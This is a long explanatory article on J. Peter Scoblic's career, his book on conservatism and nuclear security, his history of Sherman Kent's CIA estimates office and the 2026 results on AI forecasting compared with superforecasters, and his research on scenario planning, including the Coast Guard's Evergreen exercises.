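# J. Peter Scoblic: from arms-control journalism to research on strategic foresight

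## Career in journalism and the Senate, and the book "U.S. vs. Them"

J. Peter Scoblic is an American writer and researcher who began as a journalist covering nuclear weapons and later turned to the more general problem of how organizations plan for futures they cannot predict. In between, he helped run two national magazines, worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and earned a doctorate at Harvard Business School. In his only book so far, *U.S. vs. Them* (2008), he blames half a century of conservative thinking for weakening American security.

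### Posts

Scoblic studied political science at Brown University, where he wrote a paper asking whether nuclear weapons gave the United States an advantage in foreign policy. That interest got him his first prominent job, according to *Why Are We in Iraq?*, a profile in Brown's alumni magazine (Boucher, 2008). At twenty-five he became editor of *Arms Control Today*, a monthly journal about agreements between states that limit weapons or make them easier to verify. Its readers included diplomats, weapons inspectors and congressional staff. He was editor before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and had left by the end of 2003, the year Miles Pomper took over (*Miles A. Pomper*, World Politics Review).

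In 2003 he joined *The New Republic*, then a weekly political magazine. About a year later he became executive editor, the second-ranking position, and for nine months he was acting editor while his boss, Peter Beinart, promoted a book. During these years he was also a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute. There, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *J. Peter Scoblic*, he studied how ideology affected the Bush administration's ability to combat nuclear terrorism. *U.S. vs. Them* came out of that work, so he held the post before the spring of 2008.

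He was still writing for The New Republic in April 2010. The magazine's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* mentions his cover story on deterrence in the week that Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the New START treaty in Prague. By the end of that year he was working on the treaty's approval as deputy staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He was also chief foreign policy speechwriter for the committee's chairman, John Kerry, who left the Senate in early 2013. A deputy staff director is second in command of the aides who prepare hearings, draft legislation and reports, and brief the senators.

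New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also capped each country's deployed long-range missiles and bombers at 700, and its total of deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers at 800. Each side could send inspectors to check the other's numbers on site. Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, and the Senate approved this one 71 to 26 on December 22, 2010. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

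Scoblic's next editing job, as executive editor of *Foreign Policy*, is harder to date. The *Biography* he posted on his website as a doctoral student lists it after *The New Republic* and describes him as still a contributing editor. By then he was also a fellow at New America, a Washington think tank, where he studied US nuclear strategy. His doctoral research on planning under uncertainty at Harvard Business School won the school's Wyss Award for Excellence.

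In 2020 he co-founded Event Horizon Strategies, a consultancy that advises organizations on planning for the future. He became a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School at about the same time; the school's *J. Peter Scoblic* describes one of his 2020 articles as recent. GESDA's *Peter Scoblic* (2024), a short biography from a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, still lists him as a fellow there and adds an adjunct professorship at Georgetown. Arizona State University's undated *J. Peter Scoblic* lists him as a research fellow in its Future Security program.

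Sources give different titles for his role at Metaculus, an online platform where people post probability forecasts. GESDA calls him Metaculus's director of nuclear risk. *Peter Scoblic*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, lists him as "Director of Strategic Foresight." He may have held one title after the other. He was also chief strategy officer of FutureSearch, an AI startup.

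From January 2025 to March 2026 he was a Sam Nunn Distinguished Fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, where he worked on nuclear risk and AI. CSIS's *Peter Scoblic*, which dates from that fellowship, lists him as a non-resident senior associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. Web and news searches found no post that began after March 2026. He is writing a second book, a history of decision-making, for Simon & Schuster.

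### The argument of *U.S. vs. Them*

Viking published the book in the spring of 2008 with the subtitle *How a Half Century of Conservatism Has Undermined America's Security*. The 2009 paperback has a milder subtitle, *Conservatism in the Age of Nuclear Terror*.

Scoblic built the book around a puzzle about the priorities of George W. Bush's administration after September 11. He expected it to put nuclear terrorism first, which would have meant locking up loose nuclear material and stopping new states from making more. Instead, the administration moved to trim some of the funding for securing that material and prepared to invade Iraq. By the autumn of 2002, it knew that Iran was secretly enriching uranium and suspected North Korea of doing the same. Scoblic told Boucher that North Korea should have ranked first by nuclear danger and Iraq third. Many critics had already called the administration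 unilateralist or militarist, but Scoblic told Terry Gross on NPR's *Fresh Air* in July 2008 that those words described its behavior without explaining it.

His explanation starts with William F. Buckley Jr., who founded the magazine *National Review* in 1955. American conservatism had come out of the Depression and the Second World War in disarray. Buckley brought together libertarians, who wanted the government out of the economy, and traditionalists, who feared moral and religious decline. The two groups didn't agree on much, but both opposed communism, which stood for total state control of the economy and official atheism. Anti-communism therefore held the movement together and was also its foreign policy.

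Nearly everyone in Washington at the time saw the Soviet Union as a threat, but in Scoblic's account, Buckley's circle also saw the Cold War as a fight between good and evil and derived policy from that. They considered coexistence with an evil power a moral failure, so Buckley and his colleague James Burnham attacked containment, President Truman's strategy of stopping Soviet power from spreading while tolerating it where it already existed. They wanted to roll communism back. They distrusted negotiation for the same reason. A realist can bargain with a rival because the two sides share some interests, most obviously in avoiding nuclear war, but someone who thinks the rival is evil sees any bargain as immoral. They disliked even deterrence, because it left each side's survival in the other's hands, so they were drawn to missile defenses and bomb shelters, which offered some hope of winning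 a nuclear war.

The distrust of independent intelligence has the same source. CIA analysts try to work out an adversary's capabilities and intentions. Someone convinced that the adversary is evil assumes its intentions are already known, and will see a cautious estimate as naive. Scoblic's main Cold War example is "Team B," a panel of hard-liners under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes that in 1976 dismissed the CIA's estimates of Soviet power and wrote far more alarming ones. He sees the same habit in the use of intelligence before the Iraq war.

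Scoblic uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as what he calls a crucial case to show that conservatives meant what they said. Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and one in two, and he negotiated a way out. Senator Barry Goldwater, who became the Republican presidential candidate two years later, condemned the settlement as appeasement. If conservatives rejected talks even then, Scoblic reasons, they were unlikely to accept them at any other time.

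Ronald Reagan is the complicated figure in this history. In his first term he built up the nuclear arsenal, called the Soviet Union an evil empire and avoided serious arms talks. Scoblic declined to give Gross a single cause for Reagan's later change of course, but dwelt on Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that Soviet leaders may have mistaken for preparations for a first strike. Historians still argue about how close the exercise came to disaster. Reagan had feared nuclear war before then. In 1981, while recovering from an assassination attempt, he told a cardinal that God had spared him so that he could reduce the danger. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, and *National Review* ran a cover story titled "Nuclear Suicide."

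The movement lost its common enemy when the Soviet Union collapsed. Neoconservatives proposed spreading democracy as the new cause. Nationalists such as Dick Cheney and John Bolton had no interest in that and wanted no constraints on American power. Bolton joked to Scoblic that he would have invaded Iraq, given the Iraqis a copy of the Federalist Papers and left. After September 11, both groups had an enemy they could describe in the old terms, and under Bush they had the power to act.

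Scoblic argues that the administration chose Iraq because a decade of containing Saddam Hussein had become a humiliating case of coexistence with evil, and because the United States could invade Iraq but not North Korea or Iran. The administration neither went to war with those two countries nor pursued serious diplomacy with them. North Korea went on to reprocess more plutonium, and Iran kept enriching uranium. The administration's one success was Libya, which gave up its nuclear program after negotiations, on the understanding that Washington would not seek to overthrow its government. In Scoblic's view, this approach worked only because it broke the administration's own rules.

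This part of the argument doesn't fully explain why Bush picked Iraq, since all three governments were evil on the good-versus-evil view. In Scoblic's own account, Iraq differed from the others mostly in military convenience, plus a long history of irritation, and a realist could have weighed the same things. The ideology better explains why the administration wouldn't talk to the other two.

As a remedy, Scoblic proposed judging policy by measurable results, such as whether an approach to North Korea locks up or destroys more nuclear material than the alternatives. If it does, he told Gross, the regime's wickedness matters only as a reason to watch for cheating. Libya has since become an awkward example, because in 2011 NATO aircraft, including American ones, helped rebels overthrow the government that had made the bargain. North Korean officials have cited its fate ever since as a reason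 to keep their weapons.

### What the reviewers accepted and disputed

Most reviewers accepted the history. Samantha Power, later the US ambassador to the United Nations, thought Scoblic had done a great service by showing how one generation of hard-liners passed the same premises to the next. Power (2008) listed those premises in *The Democrats & National Security*, her essay for *The New York Review of Books*: no coexistence with evildoers, no negotiation, and no international institution that constrains American power. But she described his subject as "one militant strand of conservatism," which is much narrower than the book's subtitle. Kirkus Reviews' *U.S. vs. Them* called the book a "learned and lively political harangue" and found the chapters on the 1950s the most stimulating, though its reviewer warned of a slog through position papers and speeches. The praise page of Scoblic's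 website quotes a favorable passage from *The New York Times*, whose reviewer calls the book incisive and finds it especially convincing on nuclear proliferation. An author's website is likely to leave out a reviewer's doubts, so the passage is weak evidence of the reviewer's overall opinion.

The most thorough review appeared in the journal Scoblic used to edit. In *"Moral Clarity," Ideological Rigidity, Strategic Myopia* (2008), the historian Paul Boyer praised the research and writing at length but raised several objections. He doubted that "conservative" was the right word for people he would rather call radical utopians. He also thought that Scoblic shared some of the habit he was criticizing, because he sorted policymakers into two camps and paid less attention to those who fit neither, like John Foster Dulles and Condoleezza Rice. Boyer also objected that Scoblic treated apocalyptic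 language as a tactic when Truman and Kennedy used it, but took conservatives at their word.

Boyer lists many things that this framing plays down. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb, Kennedy and Johnson enlarged the arsenal, and Jimmy Carter signed a directive justifying a strategy for fighting a nuclear war. Realists had also sometimes trusted treaties and weak inspections too readily and missed secret weapons programs. This is the most serious objection, because to show that conservatism in particular undermined American security, Scoblic needs to compare it with what the other side did in power, and the book's comparison is lopsided.

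A reviewer for Antiwar.com assessed *U.S. vs. Them* (2008) from the perspective of the non-interventionist right. He found the book measured and usually persuasive, but denied that anything inherent in conservatism leads to Bush's foreign policy. He argued that libertarians and traditionalists who oppose foreign wars have an equal claim to be called conservatives. He also questioned whether proliferation was the gravest danger facing the country, and suggested renewed rivalry with a nuclear-armed Russia and a possible clash with China as alternatives. That suggestion holds up well after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

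### The treaties that Republican presidents signed

Republican presidents signed most of the major nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, which is an obvious problem for the thesis. Richard Nixon signed the first limits on long-range missiles and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. Reagan signed the INF Treaty, and George H. W. Bush signed two treaties cutting long-range weapons in 1991 and 1993.

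Scoblic answers that being a Republican and being a conservative were different things for most of this period. Eisenhower, Nixon and Gerald Ford cared more about preventing nuclear war than about bringing down the Soviet Union, and Buckley's circle opposed them for it. The elder Bush was known as a pragmatist. Reagan was a conservative who gave up the conservative position halfway through his presidency.

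This argument could easily become circular, because if signing a treaty shows that a president wasn't a real conservative, no treaty can count against the thesis. Scoblic mostly avoids this problem by showing that conservatives objected at the time, so he doesn't have to reclassify the presidents afterwards. *National Review* called the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons a "nuclear Yalta," after the 1945 conference where, in conservatives' view, Roosevelt had sold out Eastern Europe. The right turned on Nixon while he was in office, and the columnist George Will called Reagan naive over the INF Treaty.

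The INF Treaty is still a problem for Scoblic's argument. The Senate approved it 93 to 5, and many of Reagan's advisers known for doubting arms control supported it, according to HotAir's *Trump's rejection of a key pillar of Reagan conservatism* (2018). Caspar Weinberger, the hard-line defense secretary who had lost the internal fights over arms control, left office in November 1987 and chose not to oppose the treaty. Arms Control Wonk's *Echoes of a Treaty Ratification Past* (2010) attributes this to loyalty to Reagan, which may also explain many of the Senate votes. Even so, the doctrine seems to have constrained magazine editors and columnists more than conservative senators.

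George W. Bush is the hardest case for Scoblic's argument, because Scoblic presents him as the president under whom conservatism finally prevailed. In 2002 Bush signed a treaty with Russia that limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012. The treaty had no inspection rules of its own, which fits Scoblic's picture of an administration that saw little value in arms control, but it was still a negotiated limit. In Bush's second term the administration made a deal with North Korea, offered Iran talks on conditions, and in July 2008 sent a senior diplomat to meet the Iranians. Scoblic conceded to Gross that his ideological framework did not explain this last shift, which he read as an admission that the earlier policy had failed. Reagan had made a similar shift in his second term. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that Scoblic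 described conservative presidents' early policies better than their later ones.

Later events have given the thesis mixed support. All 26 votes against New START came from Republicans, but 13 Republicans voted for the treaty, which needed their votes to pass. Donald Trump took the United States out of Reagan's INF Treaty in 2019, which is the unilateralism Scoblic would have predicted. But Trump also met North Korea's ruler three times in 2018 and 2019, with no sign of the moral horror of negotiation that is supposed to drive such unilateralism.

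### Forecasting and scenario planning

Scoblic's later work depends on the distinction between forecasting and scenario planning. Forecasting means putting a probability on a defined event, so that someone can check afterwards whether it happened. Kennedy's odds of war over Cuba were a rough forecast. Nobody can grade a single guess like that, but a person who makes hundreds of them builds up a record, and a superforecaster is someone whose record ranks among the most accurate in large, scored tournaments. In scenario planning, people imagine a few contrasting but plausible futures, without estimating how likely each one is, and work out what strategy would serve in each. In the Cuban case, the Soviets might withdraw their missiles, they might stall, or a local commander might fire. Scenario planning is the main method of what Scoblic calls strategic foresight, the disciplined study of several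 imagined futures in order to sense, shape and adapt to the one that comes. Forecasts are badly calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen far more or less often than that. Scenarios can't be scored this way, so their value depends on whether thinking them through helps people prepare.

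## Sherman Kent, the CIA and the limits of prediction by people and by AI

For more than twenty years, the CIA ran a forecasting office whose accuracy nobody could measure. Scoblic told its history in *Beacon and Warning* (2018), an essay he published in the *Texas National Security Review* as a doctoral student. It won the Bobby R. Inman Award, an annual prize for student writing on intelligence and national security. Scoblic presented Sherman Kent, the office's longtime director, as both the beacon and the warning of the title. He admired Kent's working methods but thought his faith in prediction was hubris, and he saw the same faith returning in the enthusiasm for AI.

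### Kent and the Office of National Estimates

Kent taught European history at Yale, including the freshman course he had once failed. He had no government experience when he was recruited in August 1941 by the agency that became the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime forerunner. Its research branch employed about 900 scholars, who found they could answer many of the military's questions from libraries and newspapers. Kent established his reputation there in 1942, when he and his staff produced a report on Morocco in a 50-hour session before the Allied invasion of North Africa.

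After the war Kent wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949), which became one of the profession's founding texts. He sorted intelligence by time, separating descriptions of lasting facts about a country from reports on current events. The most ambitious kind estimated what other states were likely to do and how the United States might change their course. Kent thought that with enough description and reporting, analysts could make shrewd guesses about what any country would do "in any circumstance whatsoever."

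North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 surprised Washington. The CIA's new director set up the Office of National Estimates to prevent another shock, and that November he hired Kent, who ran the office from 1952 to 1967. The office had only 25 to 30 researchers, working under a board of experts, and got most of its information from the armed services, the State Department and other agencies. It used this information to draft National Intelligence Estimates, which were formal judgments about foreign developments. The agencies were supposed to agree on these judgments.

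Kent's confidence came from the universities. Physicists had built the atomic bomb, and social scientists had helped speed up war production and improve military tactics. Many scholars came to believe that societies, like physical systems, follow laws that researchers can discover. Scoblic cites the historian Hunter Heyck, who found that before 1940 no research article in the flagship journals of America's five largest social sciences described its work as "modeling" something, and that by the 1970s half of them did. Kent accepted that the social sciences might never be as precise as physics, but he thought they were already good at prediction.

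In Scoblic's view, Kent's working rules have lasted better than this theory. Kent warned analysts that they would be drawn to evidence that fitted what they already believed, a tendency psychologists now call confirmation bias. His remedy was to consider many possible explanations at once, and Scoblic sees the same idea behind scenario planning. Kent also encouraged dissent. Twenty or thirty analysts might argue over a draft paragraph by paragraph, and an Air Force representative was free to criticize the section on economics. If they couldn't settle a disagreement, they included it in the finished estimate.

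Kent's best-known rule was that estimators should give numerical odds. He once asked his colleagues to write down the probability they attached to the phrase "serious possibility," and was horrified when their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. People who had agreed on a sentence could disagree completely about what it meant. When a colleague objected that numerical odds would make the CIA sound like a bookmaker's shop, Kent said he would "rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet." Scoblic points out that in a later government-sponsored tournament, the best forecasters made the finest distinctions between probabilities.

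### Cuba, and an office nobody could audit

On September 19, 1962, the office judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. Soviet missiles had begun arriving that month, and American surveillance found them in October. The analysts had assumed that such a move would break with past Soviet practice, and that Soviet leaders understood how seriously the United States would take it. Kent defended their reasoning in print in 1964. He thought that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had acted against his country's interests, and that the analysts couldn't be blamed for failing to foresee it.

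The CIA later taught its analysts to avoid this kind of mistake. In 2005 its training school listed common errors behind intelligence failures, among them assuming that an adversary reasons as you do and offering no alternative scenarios. Michael Douglas Smith compared that list with Kent's defense in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, an article in a CIA journal. He found that the drafters had not made every error on the list, and that the office's customs had hidden some of the techniques they were accused of omitting.

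Brown (2020), a former intelligence officer, argues in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* that Kent kept analysts too far from policymakers to see how threatening American policy looked from Moscow, especially the missiles Kennedy had placed in Turkey. He also thinks they lacked the creativity to imagine that the Soviets would take so bold a gamble in Cuba. If Brown is right, better-placed analysts might have seen the danger, so their failure is poor evidence that the gamble was unpredictable.

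In 1973 Robert Gates, then a young CIA analyst and later the agency's director, listed other failures by the office, including the building of the Berlin Wall, Khrushchev's fall and the timing of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The office also had successes, such as anticipating the Soviet launch of Sputnik. But nobody could calculate its success rate, because each estimate contained many judgments, most of them worded as degrees of confidence rather than as claims that someone could check. Kent's successor as the office's director compared the estimates to the Bible, because a reader could find support in them for almost anything. Numerical odds would have helped, but the intelligence agencies resisted them for decades.

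Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, reportedly complained that the documents needed "Talmudic" interpretation, and he had his own staff write competing ones. The Nixon administration abolished the office in 1973. A group of national intelligence officers took over the estimates, and their successors on the National Intelligence Council still produce them.

Scoblic concludes that the office was often wrong and that a science of prediction proved elusive. But if nobody could audit the estimates, their error rate is unknown, and even a memorable surprise doesn't prove that the estimated odds were wrong. His evidence from outside the office is better. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments later identified the superforecasters, had found that geopolitical experts were on the whole no more accurate than well-informed citizens. Nearly all economists missed the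 2008 financial crisis. Forecasts can also change what they describe. For example, a hawkish estimate of Soviet plans might lead Washington to arm, and Moscow would arm in response.

### The argument about AI

By 2018 Scoblic thought that Big Data and AI were reviving the mood of the 1950s. He quoted three University of Toronto scholars who expected machines to replace human prediction with something cheaper and better, as they had done with arithmetic. His reply comes down to this:

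1. Some uncertainty about the future cannot be removed.
2. The best defense against surprise is therefore to imagine several futures and work backward to their early signs in the present.
3. Imagination belongs to humans.
4. By handing more and more of its thinking to machines, the United States risks weakening its imagination.
5. That would make it worse at anticipating events, and so less secure.

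Scoblic accepted that AI had a central role in prediction, and thought that people and machines together might forecast better than before. He wanted researchers to test that hope "instead of being swept away."

Kent is an odd forerunner for the AI enthusiasts. In his 1964 defense, which Brown quotes, he named two alternatives to his own method, the "programmer" with his computer and the medicine man, and plainly thought little of either. He resembles the enthusiasts only in a more general way, in that both expected enough information and the right method to reveal what states were going to do.

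### How AI forecasters have done

The main public comparison between AI and superforecasters is ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. It generates some questions automatically from data series such as share prices and takes the others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, published earlier in 2026, superforecasters still led by 0.017 on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The institute projected a tie for November.

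In July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind became statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's was the first named system to rank above them on the market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gave the scores on the benchmark's 100-point index as 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and answering "50 percent" every time would score 50.

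AI has done about as well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of around fifty questions. In the spring of 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On August 20, with the summer cup still running, a bot led with 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. Those standings persuaded de Neufville (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026) that AI was close to the best humans. A year earlier, he had written that it couldn't compete with them. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the matter.

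Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has the opposite interest, disputes the July result in *Not So Fast*. ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, mostly from people working alone, although teams forecast better. Humans and machines also answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for this statistically, and it admits that the adjustment gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying the market prices they see, since one earlier model's forecasts had matched those prices almost exactly. Dominus (2026) calculated in August that, after accounting for the number of entrants tested, neither the superforecasters nor any other entrant, human or machine, had clearly beaten those prices.

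Another Metaculus contest avoids the problem of the old baseline because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on December 1 that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to luck. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had won by 20 points.

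None of this removes the uncertainty in Scoblic's first premise. A score of 69 is far below 100, though some of the gap may reflect mistakes that a better forecaster would avoid. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because chance accounts for most of the remaining error. The near-tie in 2026 is consistent with their view, but also with AI passing the human level as it continues to improve. According to Astral Codex Ten, the next year or two should settle the question.

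### Questions that AI forecasters haven't mastered

Policymakers often want to know what will happen if they act. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to in November thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions. Causal questions are harder still. A recession might follow an election because the new government caused it, or the government might have won because the economy was already failing. To test whether AI can distinguish between such explanations, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

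This is a serious gap for the kind of work Kent's office did, because his most ambitious category of intelligence included how American action might change another state's course. The political theorist Willmoore Kendall made a similar complaint in his review of Kent's 1949 book. According to Brown, Kendall thought Kent's approach might suit simple predictions but not "contingent" ones, where the outcome depends on several things interacting.

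AI forecasters also have little track record on distant or very unusual events, and, like human forecasters, they have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. OpenAI announced in September that AI had solved one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

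These misses support Scoblic's second premise. One of the more accurate guides on Todd's list was *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how powerful AI might arrive. By his account, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the story. A reader who had taken it seriously as one possible future would have been better prepared than someone relying on the superforecasters' numbers. But it is only one scenario, and plenty of others about AI look much worse in hindsight.

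### Whether imagination belongs to humans

The third premise is the weakest. Scoblic asserted it without citing any test, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, which takes some kind of invention. This helped change de Neufville's mind about forecasting. Success in mathematics makes it hard to claim that only humans have imagination, but it doesn't show that AI writes good scenarios, because an imagined future can't be checked the way a proof can.

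The fourth premise doesn't depend on the third, because people might lose the habit of imagining futures even if machines could do it well. Harford makes this case by comparing scenario planning to essay writing. Someone who has an AI write an essay may get an excellent text but misses the thinking that goes into drafting it. He argues that scenario planning is likewise valuable partly because it makes experts and decision makers think hard together. He also cites research by Tetlock and two colleagues in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarization. That is evidence that forecasting can change the people who do it, but it doesn't show that people who use AI forecasts become less imaginative.

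Cheap forecasts might have the opposite effect. De Neufville points out that decision makers need to explore many possibilities and understand what would make each more likely, and that assembling human forecasters for this is often too slow and expensive. Astral Codex Ten asked a FutureSearch system whether American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it gave a 7 percent chance, with reasons and 212 sources. A planning team could run dozens of such questions in an afternoon and spend the time it saved arguing about the answers. This part of Scoblic's warning still needs testing, because teams might instead just take the number and move on.

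### Later work on AI

Scoblic later worked for FutureSearch himself. This was at most a partial reversal, since he had already conceded much to AI in 2018. His fellowship at the Nuclear Threat Initiative focused on how AI could affect decisions during a nuclear crisis.

His book in progress covers the same subject as the Kent essay over a longer period. According to NTI, it traces how some people have tried to turn decisions into calculations while others have tried to keep human judgment involved, from the first efforts to optimize strategy to present-day AI.

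## Doctoral research on uncertainty and the Coast Guard's scenario planning

In his Harvard dissertation, *Learning from the Future*, Scoblic (2020) argued that organizations plan better for an uncertain future when they imagine several plausible ones. He drew on the economics of uncertainty and the early history of nuclear strategy, then studied the US Coast Guard, which had planned this way for about twenty years.

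### Knight's uncertainty and Kahn's invented wars

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. With risk, people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. They can calculate this, as with dice, or get it from past records, as an insurer does with house fires. With uncertainty they can do neither.

Economists often take this to mean only that the probabilities are unknown. Scoblic looked at why they are unknown and concluded that the defining feature of uncertainty is the lack of any comparable past case. Knight's own text supports him, since it describes some situations as so close to unique that nobody can form a group of similar ones. Foss (2024), in *How is Strategic Management Useful in a World of Knightian Uncertainty?*, reads Knight in much the same way, as saying that people estimate probabilities by classifying cases, and when they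 can't, they form an image of the future and act on that. The two readings aren't fully independent, since in a related paper, *How is strategy useful in a world of Knightian uncertainty* (2024), Foss thanks Scoblic for discussions. The running example in that paper is Thomas Edison, who had to plan an electric lighting system with no earlier one to learn from.

The rereading suggests a different remedy. Collecting more data is the obvious response to a missing number, but a planner who lacks a comparison might benefit from inventing one.

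It also makes uncertainty a matter of degree, since a new situation can resemble old ones in some respects and not in others. In a slide presentation, *Managing Geopolitical Risks Through Strategic Foresight*, Scoblic (2021) replaced Knight's two categories with a continuum from ignorance through uncertainty to risk. But someone still has to decide which resemblances count, so two careful people could disagree about whether a situation is uncertain at all.

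Scoblic used this idea to explain the work of Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in the 1950s. Commanders could study centuries of wars, but none between two countries with hydrogen bombs. Kahn wrote imaginary accounts of how such a war might start and unfold, to give strategists what he called "ersatz experience." In Mechanical Dolphin's three-part interview *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Scoblic described scenarios as fake analogies that give people something to compare a surprise with, so that they aren't left flailing.

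Businesses later borrowed the method. According to *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, a history of the method's spread in the United States and Britain, corporate planners used scenarios to supplement their calculations.

Invented experience contains only what its author thought of, while strategists in a real war would learn things they had never considered. Scoblic acknowledges this weakness in his slides with the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. This is one reason to have many people write scenarios together, though a group can share a blind spot.

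### Why several futures should be better than one

Managers facing a new problem tend to look for an old one that resembles it. When none fits well, they may settle for a poor match. The match gives them an expectation, which psychologists call a focal hypothesis. Confirmation bias, which Kent warned his analysts about, then makes that expectation hard to give up.

Scoblic argues that imagining several futures interrupts this process before one expectation takes hold. Each future offers a different explanation of the same facts. Someone with three explanations in mind has a reason to ask which facts would distinguish between them, and is less likely to treat the first plausible story as the only one.

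He told Mechanical Dolphin that American officials made this mistake in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. They believed they were dealing with an evil empire, so they assumed the Soviets had knowingly attacked a civilian plane. In fact, the Soviets thought the United States was testing their defenses. Later that month, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw signals of an American missile attack on his screen. According to his training, the missiles were real, but he thought an error was more plausible, and he was right.

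These stories show why a second explanation is worth having, but not that scenario exercises lead people to think of one. Scoblic's essay on this point is theoretical rather than experimental. He told Mechanical Dolphin that scenarios should make rival powers less likely to misread each other, but called this "a testable hypothesis, not a sacred belief."

Some evidence suggests that foresight is profitable, but it doesn't test this mechanism. NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University, cites a long-term study of large European firms that found significant gains in profit and market value among those that used foresight in their planning. Well-run firms might simply be more likely both to use foresight and to make such gains.

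Scenarios can also make planners fixate on one future, which is the problem they are supposed to prevent. A planner who has spent weeks on an especially good story may begin to see signs of it everywhere. Scoblic warned Mechanical Dolphin that planners can adopt a scenario as their focal hypothesis even while telling themselves that it isn't a prediction.

### How the Coast Guard builds its scenarios

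The Coast Guard rescues people, intercepts drug shipments and responds to oil spills, and it has traditionally rewarded quick reactions. In 1998 its leaders, worried about the lack of long-term planning, began a scenario exercise called Long View. They reviewed it after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and started a new round in 2003 under the name Project Evergreen. The exercise repeats every four years, matching the term of the commandant, the service's top officer. More than 600 people had taken part by the time the U.S. Coast Guard (2013) published an account of the method. The account is partly promotional but frank about what went wrong.

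In the third Evergreen cycle (2009 to 2013), for example, a core team of officers, enlisted members, civilians and consultants did months of research and interviews and held workshops on trends such as energy prices. Participants predicted where each trend would be in fifteen years, then imagined what might speed it up or derail it.

In 2010 the team chose four drivers of change that the Coast Guard couldn't control and gave each two possible settings, which made sixteen combinations. Senior leaders picked five, and the team wrote about 25 pages on each.

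| Scenario | US economy | Disruptions | Federal government's role | Global mobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dude, Where's My Sovereignty? | Weak | Novel | Limited | Fluid |
| Quantum Leap | Strong | Novel | Substantial | Fluid |
| Dragon v. Tiger | Strong | Traditional | Substantial | Hindered |
| Treading Water | Weak | Novel | Limited | Hindered |
| Bet on the Wrong Horse | Weak | Traditional | Substantial | Fluid |

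Some of these futures challenged what planners were likely to believe. In Bet on the Wrong Horse, the United States has spent heavily to fight climate change, but new research suggests that the threat was overstated. In Treading Water, which the team wrote years before Covid-19, a series of deadly pandemics pushes countries into protectionism, and the Coast Guard's needs include a health system that can protect its members.

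The five futures differed widely, but both of those with a limited federal government also had a weak economy. Nobody therefore had to plan for a prosperous country with a small government, or to question the assumption that prosperity and small government wouldn't occur together.

In 2011 about 130 people attended two strategy workshops, one for mid-grade personnel and one for senior officers. Each group designed the ideal Coast Guard for its own scenario. The exercise was meant to find "robust" ideas, which would help, or at least do no harm, in all five futures. This cycle produced 32 of them, stated as needs the service would have to meet.

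One need identified in the scenario exercise was for the Coast Guard to carry out its full range of safety, security and environmental work underwater. The service specifically cited this need in 2012 when it set up a team to catalog its underwater requirements. That is an unusually clear link between a scenario exercise and a decision. But the Coast Guard might well have formed the team anyway, because the Deepwater Horizon oil spill had exposed the same weakness in 2010 and smugglers had been using partly submerged vessels since at least 2006.

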